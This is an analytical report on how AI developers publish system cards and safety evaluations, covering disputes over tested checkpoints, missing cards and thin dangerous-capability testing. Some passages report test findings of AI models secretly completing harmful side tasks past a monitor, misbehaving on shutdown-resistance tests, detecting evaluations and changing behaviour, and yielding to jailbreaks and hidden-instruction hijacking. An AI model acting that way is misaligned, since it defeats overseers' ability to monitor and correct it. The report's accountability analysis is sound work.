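OpenAI published the card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the day of release. A dispute followed over which checkpoint the company had tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz noticed that o1 often scored lower than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well as the released model. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had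 not received a substantive answer two days later.

On December 19, two weeks after releasing o1, OpenAI (2024) added an explanation to the system card. It had run the ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the released version. But it had run the dangerous capability evaluations on a "near-final" checkpoint, which the outside red teamers had also used. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the tests used to decide whether OpenAI could release o1 were run on a different model, but wrong to assume the same of the refusal tests, though the original card had given him no way to know.

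OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were incremental. The base model was the same, and the released version was mainly better at following instructions and formats. But Roon had blamed poor instruction following for the low scores, so the released version might have scored higher. A model that fails a hacking test because it misuses the tools may pass once it handles them properly. METR, one of the outside testers, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious in this way.

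None of this shows that o1 was dangerous. OpenAI had rated it low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz thought a few of those ratings might be one level too low but would have been surprised by a "High" rating. He worried that the same mistakes could hide a more capable model's true level of risk.

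The card was also out of date within two weeks. OpenAI launched an improved o1 on December 17 and wrote in a footnote that the card did not cover it.

OpenAI handled the next model better. The *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, lists the checkpoints and states that all the tests used the launched version, except red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants.

### Deep research

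Deep research is an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced its release to ChatGPT Pro subscribers on February 2, 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published 23 days later, explains that the agent ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release until April. Subscribers therefore had access to the agent for 23 days before OpenAI published a card for either it or o3.

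Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted that deep research launched without a card or even a brief discussion of red teaming. He noted that it had doubled the previous result on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Mowshowitz, in *We're in Deep Research*, wrote that the release went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. His argument is stronger under the White House text than under the looser Seoul text.

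OpenAI responded that it had tested the agent before giving it to anyone. According to its *Deep research System Card* page, the company then did more human probing and automated testing of selected risks before a wider release. Starting with a smaller group is sensible if the extra tests might change the product. But anyone willing to pay could join this group, and OpenAI could have published its existing results on the first day and added the rest later.

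The timing was also awkward because OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited "transparent reporting" among the ways the company was advancing its safety work. That update came out on February 7, 18 days before the deep research card.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because the model was "not a frontier model". Omitting the card was probably consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models more capable than the existing frontier. OpenAI released the stronger o3 the same month, with a card.

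The decision is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier descriptions of its practice. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, written when the company had published only two system cards, called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability. It said OpenAI published them for "new AI systems that we deploy", with no exception for systems behind the frontier. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI also listed "releasing system cards" among the company's safety work in a statement to the US Senate. Neither statement was a promise, but both gave outsiders reason to expect a card.

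GPT-4.1 was also considerably better at the work OpenAI designed it for. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI soon offered the model to ordinary ChatGPT users as well as developers.

CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems, had found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. This was a single test by a company that sells such testing. But OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, so customers had no equivalent account from OpenAI to compare it with.

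Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for not being clearer that it had dropped an earlier commitment on safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). A missing card can mean that the developer tested a model and kept the results private, or that it no longer considered the tests necessary, and customers could not tell which was true of GPT-4.1.

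### The Pro versions

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which take longer and cost more. Since at least o3-pro, it has released several without cards of their own. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but it covers only Thinking.

Mahajan and a coauthor could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro (*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, 2026). But OpenAI had published some of its capability scores, which were high. The model scored 83.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

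The two had discovered the problem by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were much higher than they expected, but they could not check them against OpenAI's results because that Pro version had no card either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, names the Instant and Thinking versions.

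After readers objected, Mahajan and a coauthor added a correction saying that Pro was probably the same underlying model, set up to make several attempts in parallel and choose the best. One reader suggested that OpenAI therefore saw no need for separate tests, since a model that is safe to release should remain safe when someone builds such a system around it. That argument holds only if the original tests cover what the model can do with the extra computation.

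OpenAI has not always been confident that a standard model's test results apply to its Pro version. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that OpenAI ran its biological tests on Pro too, because parallel attempts can raise scores and the model was near a capability threshold. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* gives a more explicit policy, under which OpenAI treated the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tested Pro separately in certain areas. This seems a reasonable compromise, and readers can at least see which results OpenAI carried over from the standard model.

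Mahajan and the coauthor thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters also protected the Pro version. They worried more that researchers would underestimate what the best available systems could do.

### Anthropic's supplements and lighter tests

Anthropic's 2024 addenda show the limits of treating a new model as an update. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, was the strongest model Anthropic was selling and outperformed Claude 3 Opus on most of the company's benchmarks, but Anthropic documented it only in an addendum to the Claude 3 card. A second addendum in October covered an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The addenda reported new results, which is better than assuming the old ones still held.

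By 2026, Anthropic was publishing separate cards even for models that were not its most capable. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". It still tested the model under its safety framework and found the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

The exemption now applies to some of the tests within the card. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests to measure Claude Haiku 5.5's ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and skipped tests with human experts and participants, because the model was "not at the frontier". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it relied partly on its finding that the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy.

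The results partly support both decisions. Haiku 5.5 scored below Claude Opus 5 on the automated weapons tests, and Anthropic still gave it the same safeguards as Opus 5. But a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the result did not change Anthropic's conclusion.

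Anthropic did not take the same shortcut with alignment, on the grounds that a less capable model can still behave in unintended ways. It tested whether Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, a rate that could not have been inferred from Opus 5.5's 49%.

### Anthropic's corrections

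Anthropic's more recent problems have been errors and revisions. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview was dated April 7, 2026. The next day, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the group's latest report.

A change to the Claude Fable 5 card mattered more to users. In the original version, quoted in a forum post, Anthropic said it would limit the model's usefulness for building rival frontier models and that users would not be able to see when this happened. On June 11, two days after the date on the card, Anthropic revised the passage and noted that the previous text had described the "initial version" of these safeguards. A customer who read only the first version could have misjudged when the model was giving its best answer.

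The number of changes is a poor guide to their importance. ConductAtlas's *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record from a site that tracks company documents, counts 251 modified sentences in a July revision of the Sonnet 5 card, but many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers.

### The 2026 flagships and restricted releases

Among the 2026 flagships, GPT-6 Astra has the clearest record of a card published on the day of release. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaching California's SB 53 over Astra and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, but not over a late card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is dated June 9, and readers were quoting it before the June 11 revision, so any delay in posting it was very short. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, the same month as the model, but it is unconfirmed whether both came out on the same day.

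It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra had a card. In late November, when the model was already public, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, none of them for GPT-6.2 Astra. They included a full card for GPT-6 Cyber and, for GPT-6.1 Terra, an addendum to the Astra card. The page shows only a short selection of updates, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have had a card.

Both companies have published cards for models with restricted access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a full card even though only selected partners had access, and its later cards cover the restricted Mythos and public Fable versions together. Models still inside the company are harder to track. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, noted that a 6.1 model already existed while outsiders were still assessing Astra.

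### When an exemption is reasonable

The exemption for models behind the frontier is justified in the same way as Google's borrowed results. That reasoning usually holds for dangerous capabilities, though there are exceptions such as Haiku's RNA result. It doesn't hold for safeguards, because a weaker model may be easier to jailbreak. GPT-4.1 needed at least its own refusal and jailbreak results, and a comparison with GPT-4o in coding, the area where GPT-4.1 had improved most.

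A developer can reasonably release a preview without a complete card while a small, vetted group helps it find problems. Deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a much wider group, so that justification did not apply to them. If a model is stronger than any the developer has documented, releasing it to the public as a preview without a complete card means people can use it before they can read about its risks.

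An update to an older model may need only an addendum if the developer reruns the tests the update could affect. A formatting fix, for example, should not require another biology study. But version numbers are a poor guide to whether an addendum is enough, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet surpassed the best Claude 3 model. The o1 case shows that even a modest change in how well a model follows instructions can make old capability scores unreliable.

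Product features are the easiest to overlook, because the underlying model may not have changed. A new menu or a way to export files needs no card, but web browsing, better tools and parallel attempts can make the same model much more capable. Deep research also used a new model. OpenAI itself had argued for covering such products in its comment to NTIA, where it wrote that a system's effects depend partly on "factors other than the model".

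## What do Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere publish?

Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all signed the Seoul commitments, but they publish very different things. Amazon tested its flagship model against the capability thresholds in its own safety framework. Microsoft wrote a long technical report on its main reasoning model but treated dangerous capability evaluations as out of scope. Mistral and Cohere mostly describe what their models can do and how to run them.

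The companies' promises differ too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looked for nine elements in each published framework, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft's framework had all nine, Amazon's had eight and Cohere's had four. Mistral was not among the twelve companies with a published framework. A framework can include an element without handling it well. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median developer scored between 16% and 21% on each of four aspects of risk management.

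### Amazon

Amazon's main general-purpose models are called Nova. Amazon (2024) covered the first group in a single document, titled as both a technical report and a model card. It describes three general models, an image generator and a video generator, and includes results on core skills, agent tasks, long texts, speed and human ratings. Amazon also publishes service cards, which explain to customers the uses and limits of its cloud AI services.

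Amazon used the combined form again for Nova Premier. It put this model forward as its flagship for a December 2025 transparency index from Stanford CRFM (2025), a research center on general-purpose models. In the report, Amazon explained in useful detail how it ran its benchmarks. For example, on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, it generated five answers to each problem and averaged the results. It also measured some rivals' scores itself, through the same interfaces their customers use.

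A separate write-up covers the dangerous capability tests. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Amazon assessed whether Nova Premier exceeded the company's critical thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. These are the three areas in Amazon's safety framework.

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which cites the Seoul commitments, Amazon promises not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds the framework's risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The Nova Premier evaluation applies those thresholds to a named model, which makes Amazon's promise easier to check than most, but customers have to look beyond the model card to find all the evidence.

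Nova Premier is also a 2025 model, and its results do not establish that stronger successors are safe. In its report to the OECD, Amazon wrote that it evaluates Nova models with "maximal capability assessments", which test the most a model can do, and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a threshold. This commits Amazon to a practice for later models, but the description includes no results for any of them.

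### Microsoft

Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, including OpenAI's, and builds its own. It publishes model cards for its small Phi models and for a newer group called MAI, short for Microsoft AI. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, is the most fully documented of these.

Microsoft published the technical report with almost no delay. *Microsoft's Approach to LLM* (Huang, 2026) dates the report to June 2, 2026, and Microsoft's sales catalogue lists a preview version of the model dated June 1 (Microsoft, *MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). Customers had to request access at first anyway.

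Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* is much less useful than the technical report. Its entries for training time, supported languages and acceptable use all read "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. The same phrase appears under output formats, though the catalogue page lists text. For safety results, the card refers readers to the technical report.

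Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) runs to more than 100 pages and covers ordinary safety at length. Microsoft built about 9,500 jailbreak prompts and compared its model with three rivals. Simple one-step attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 5.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 26.8% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and 26.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rivals' results included their developers' safety filters, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to Microsoft.

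Microsoft's internal red-teamers also ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversational turns long. Separate testing by another Microsoft team and outside vendors found that the model provided material in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to provide in English. Microsoft reported that further training closed much but not all of this gap.

But the report leaves out two important subjects. The internal red-teaming did not cover tool use, although Microsoft promotes the model for coding work in which it edits files and runs tests. Microsoft also wrote that structured dangerous capability evaluations were "out of scope for this release". It did score the model's responses to sensitive requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but this tests the model's safeguards rather than its capability.

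This omission looks odd given that Microsoft promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to make public a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification, while protecting dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The classification runs from low to critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release.

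Microsoft may still have kept its promise, because the framework covers only some models. The company first screens a model with general benchmarks, such as tests of reasoning and software engineering. Only a model with frontier capabilities gets the deeper assessment of weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The framework requires the screening for models that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

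MAI-Thinking-1 may fall below those legal limits. Microsoft reports that it uses about 35 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, before reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. EU law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning would bring the total closer to the European limit.

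If this is the reason, Microsoft could have said so in a sentence. The model card contains no risk classification and no reference to the framework, so a customer cannot tell whether Microsoft screened the model and found no cause for concern or decided that the framework did not apply to it.

Microsoft gave more relevant numbers for a smaller and more restricted model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), dated July 27, the day of release, covers a model that finds and fixes security flaws. On its own, the model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of exploiting real flaws in web applications, and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing attacks.

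The zeros are hard to interpret because Microsoft tested the release checkpoint with its safety training in place, so the model may simply have refused. Microsoft's red team did more work after these benchmarks, including automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. An unnamed outside party found no critical-severity problems. The card has few figures from this work, and again no risk classification or mention of the framework.

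The cyber model is also only one part of MDASH, a Microsoft product that scans code using several models. Microsoft reported that adding it raised MDASH's score on the CyberGym hacking test from 88.4% to 95.95%. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reports that MDASH passes the hardest cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A customer would therefore need information on both models, and on how they work together, to understand what the product can do.

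Microsoft's framework covers another developer's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. When Microsoft resells an OpenAI model unchanged, OpenAI's card is likely to be the main public account of the model's risks. This avoids duplication if the card is good. But when OpenAI publishes no card, as with GPT-4.1, a company that buys the model through Microsoft is likely to lack that account.

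Microsoft's cards for its coding models are more systematic than the one for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) and *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash Model Card* (2026) both list the model's size, training dates and release date in a table, with a link to a summary of the training data. Both also name an authorized representative in Ireland, and the first has a separate line for the EU release date. The format seems to be based more on European paperwork than on the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic.

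### Mistral

Mistral Medium 3.5 combines previously separate models for chat, reasoning and coding. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* cites the model card for basic facts, such as the model's 128 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page that also covers later versions, gives the release date as April 29, 2026. The Free Systems collection has a card for this model, dated May 2026, and another for a later Mistral model, Le Chaton Fat.

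Mistral's documents are mainly instructions for using the model. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* summarizes one version of the card as covering the model's capabilities, how to access it and its price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Another version, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, explains how to install the model and connect it to Mistral's coding tool. This information is useful to software developers, but it does not help anyone judge whether the model could assist with a cyberattack.

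As of December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, Mistral also had none to compare these documents with. For the Stanford index, Amazon submitted its own report on its flagship model, while the Stanford team had to prepare the one on Mistral Medium 3.

Mistral classifies Medium 3.5 as a "General Purpose AI Model". This is the ordinary category in EU law, which places heavier duties on models with systemic risk. If the classification is correct, the law may impose fewer duties on Mistral for this model, but the promise made at Seoul to publish a framework applied to Mistral as a company.

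### Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, released Command A in March 2025. The model card from Cohere Labs (2025) briefly introduces the model and refers readers to a technical report. The report followed in April and is mostly about how Cohere trained the model and how well it does business tasks. Samadi nevertheless studied it alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, as one of the documents in which developers make their safety reasoning public.

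Cohere released its next model, Command A Reasoning, in August 2025. In its release notice, Cohere (2025) focused on the model's tool use, its 23 languages and its technical specifications. The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows* adds that Cohere tested the model for harms including child abuse, self-harm, violence, sexual content and conspiracy theories, and checked that it did not refuse too many legitimate requests. Cohere claimed that the model balanced these two aims better than competing models. These tests are worthwhile, but none of the listed subjects is a dangerous capability such as help with biological weapons.

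Command A+ followed on May 20, 2026. Cohere's *Command A+* (2026) describes the model as by far the strongest in the Command A family and lists its size, inputs, outputs and hardware needs. The page is a reference for developers, similar in purpose to Mistral's.

Cohere's testing fits its framework fairly well, because the framework requires little on catastrophic risks. When introducing the framework, Cohere (2025) emphasized "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers, such as keeping their data private. METR found that the framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and that it has no capability thresholds. Cohere could therefore follow it without testing whether a model helps people make weapons.

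### Do developers behind the frontier owe less?

The usual defense of shorter documents is that a weaker model adds little danger when people can already use a stronger one. This is a reasonable argument for doing fewer tests. A long trial with human participants, for instance, is hard to justify for a model that does poorly on basic biology questions. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers that have not reached the frontier, begins with low-cost evaluations. But outsiders still need the results of these evaluations to know whether the developer was right to stop testing there.

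A company whose models trail overall can also lead in one dangerous area. In November 2026, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced that MAI Cyber 2 Flash had beaten GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. One benchmark result does not show that the two models are equally dangerous, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to choose a flattering comparison. Still, a developer that advertises such a result can hardly argue that its model is too weak to need a cybersecurity evaluation.

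The gap is also narrowing in general coding. Microsoft reported that MAI Code 2, released the same day, reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, recommends the model for complex work such as deep debugging and changes across many files.

Mistral Medium 3.5 and Command A+ should be judged by whether they add anything to the open-weight models already available, not by comparison with the leading closed models. Mistral and Cohere cannot filter requests to a downloaded copy, and an attacker might prefer a weaker model with no filters to a stronger one that refuses. Thinking Machines Lab at least addressed whether Inkling adds anything to existing open-weight models, though it gave no scores to support its answer.

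A focus on businesses, like Cohere's, is a better defense when the developer controls who gets the model. Microsoft, for example, limits MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to approved MDASH customers, which reduces the chance of misuse. But VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports that Cohere made Command A+ free to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can now use it, not only the customers Cohere had in mind.

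Businesses also need safety information for their own protection. A company that connects a model to its email and files should know how often hidden instructions can hijack the model, which ordinary benchmarks do not measure. Developers that sell to businesses can still test for severe risks, as Amazon did with Nova Premier.

A proportionate card for these models could be short. It could compare the model with the strongest similar one, give scores from a few inexpensive biology and cybersecurity tests, and state whether safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic's weapons testing for Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to this.

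| Company and model | Main documents | Dangerous capability evaluations | Connection to own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova Premier (2025) | Technical report and model card, with a separate safety evaluation | Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Tested against its thresholds |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Technical report and short model card | Out of scope, though the report has figures for refusals and jailbreaks | Not mentioned in the model card |
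| Mistral, Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Model cards focused on use | None in ConductAtlas' summary | No framework as of December 2025 |
| Cohere, Command A+ (May 2026) | Model page with specifications | No sign of any | Framework has no capability thresholds |

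## What do Meta and the leading Chinese developers publish?

Meta published few results on dangerous capabilities with Llama 4 in 2025, but it published a safety report of more than 150 pages for its next flagship in 2026. Four leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, describe their training methods in far more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic does, but publish little or nothing on whether their models could help with a biological attack or a cyberattack.

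| Meta release | Main document | Chemical and biological risk | Cyber risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Paper | "Marginal" findings, no scores | Same | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Paper | No significant help in a trial with people | No significant help in a trial with people | Not covered |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Model card | Tests described, no scores | No catastrophic risk found, no scores | Not covered |
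| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Safety report | Probably high before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Evaluation report | High before safeguards | High not ruled out before safeguards | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | Launch post | One mode held back for safety testing | Same | Same |
| Muse Spark 1.2 as open weights, October 2026 | Model card, with a full report promised | Met Meta's release thresholds | Same | Same |

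### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta released all the Llama models with open weights. The Llama 2 paper reports that more than 350 people red-teamed the model, and that Meta tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper describes the findings as marginal but gives no scores, so readers cannot check that description.

A year later, the Llama 3 paper described two experiments with human participants. In one, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, either with the internet alone or with Llama 3 as well. In the other, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, attempted a hacking exercise with and without the model. Meta found no significant improvement from using Llama 3 in either experiment. Trials like these are slow and usually small, but they come closer than a multiple-choice test to measuring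 what an attacker could do.

Meta then published less about a newer model, Llama 4, which came out with a model card and no paper. Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests for weapons and built hacking challenges around specific threats. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but published no scores to support this.

### The Muse Spark report

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and kept the weights closed, which Fortune (2026) noted was a change from its earlier practice. On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a stricter safety framework and a new series of Safety & Preparedness Reports. The company promised that these reports would cover its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it was still working on.

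The first of them, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated April 28, which suggests that Meta published it 20 days after launch. The gap may have been shorter, since Meta was already referring readers to the report on launch day and April 28 could be the date of a revision.

Meta found that, before safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Under Meta's framework, this means the model's abilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta responded by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring for persistent misuse. It then judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", the level it requires for release.

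Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it did not name, on tests that covered "bottlenecks", the obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical bottlenecks, 50.0 on biological ones and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. One of the other models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 respectively. By this measure, people could already download a model nearly as useful to an attacker as the one Meta was putting behind safeguards. Meta may have withheld the name to avoid advertising the model, but this also left the companies hosting it without a warning.

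Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, but completed none of the full attack scenarios in a harder test. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside testing company Irregular, similarly found that the model could handle individual attack techniques but could not reliably combine them into a complete operation.

Meta also rated the risk of losing control of Muse Spark as moderate or lower. The model struggled to pursue a hidden goal while doing its main task, which it would need to do to evade a monitor. But it misbehaved 47.7% of the time on a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behavior such as resisting shutdown. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the same test. Meta considered Muse Spark's result acceptable for now.

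Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found evidence that this had changed the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. It admitted that behavioral tests alone cannot rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make all its results look credible. Meta had described the weaknesses of its tests in much less detail for every Llama model.

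### Did later Muse Spark releases keep the detail?

Meta wrote a separate report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several agents work on a problem at once. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the mode stayed at the same risk levels as the ordinary model. Google gave no comparable results for its February 2026 Deep Think update, and OpenAI published none for GPT-5.4 Pro.

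Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, 2026, and published an announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* the same day. The model's CyBench score had risen to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. This judgment was cautious, because the model succeeded less than 1% of the time on two harder tests, one of writing exploits and one of carrying out complete attacks.

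The report is more than 100 pages long, and its scorecards compare the new model with the old one. The agentic misalignment score fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, and hidden instructions hijacked the new model in 0.7% of attempts on AgentDojo, compared with 11.9% for the old one. But the two reports give different scores for the same model, the original Muse Spark, on one jailbreak test. Its score was 44.6% in the first report and 25.2% in the second, probably because Meta had changed how it ran the test.

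Meta repeated most of its biological and chemical tests but referred readers to the first report for the bottleneck results. This is a weakness because Muse Spark 1.1 did better than its predecessor on several biology tests, including one on getting past DNA-order screening. New bottleneck results could hardly have changed Meta's rating, since it had already rated the unprotected model as high risk, but they could have shown how much the danger had grown.

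The record is patchier after July. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on August 5, according to Willison's blog, and 1.3 four weeks later. It held back 1.3's strongest reasoning mode until it had finished "additional safety testing" (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026)). Meta was right to finish the tests before releasing that mode, but users of the other modes also needed to know what it had found. It is unclear whether Meta published a full safety report for 1.3 or for the closed version of 1.2. If it did not, it fell short of the expectations it set in April.

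### Meta's return to open weights

In August, Meta said it would focus on open-weight models again. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company had released a small one, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, is a good example of a proportionate one. Meta did not consider the model powerful enough for its framework to apply but assessed it anyway. It ran six biology and chemistry tests and published the scores next to those of similar models. For cybersecurity and loss of control, it inferred a rating of moderate or lower because Muse Glimmer was weaker than the first Muse Spark. That inference is mostly sound, although Meta's monitoring also protected Muse Spark, and a downloaded model lacks that protection.

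Meta opened the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and described the full evaluation report as "available soon".

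Publishing the full report late is a familiar fault with closed models, but it matters more for Muse Spark Open because people can download the model. Meta had found that the previous version, 1.1, needed several layers of safeguards in two risk areas, and some of them, such as monitoring accounts over time, cannot be applied to a downloaded copy. The model's trained refusals remain, but the copy's owner can weaken them with further training, and Meta provides software for retraining the model for legitimate purposes. Readers therefore need to know what the model can do after somebody has removed its refusals, which even strong refusal scores for the original copy do not show.

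For now, Meta decides model by model whether to open the weights. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would open that one too, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

Chinese developers have embraced open weights, and researchers told CBS News that this was helping China narrow the gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The main document published with a Chinese release is usually a technical report written for other engineers.

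DeepSeek set the pattern with its December 2024 report on V3, which gives the model's number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). It also explains the architecture and the engineering that kept costs down. But unlike the GPT-4 system card, it includes no tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

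The other three companies published similar reports in 2025. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. Moonshot gave similar detail for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and Z.ai did so for GLM-4.5. Their reports on newer flagship models, like DeepSeek's on V4-Pro, still focus on training and performance and include little or no testing for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba also has not released the weights of some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, so outsiders cannot download those models and run the missing tests themselves.

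Some of these reports do include safety results. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 compares how well Kimi K2 and its Chinese rivals withstood harmful requests and jailbreaks. Z.ai scored GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities and mental health. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. These efforts address how readily a model gives harmful answers, or how to block them, but they do not measure how much the model could help a determined attacker.

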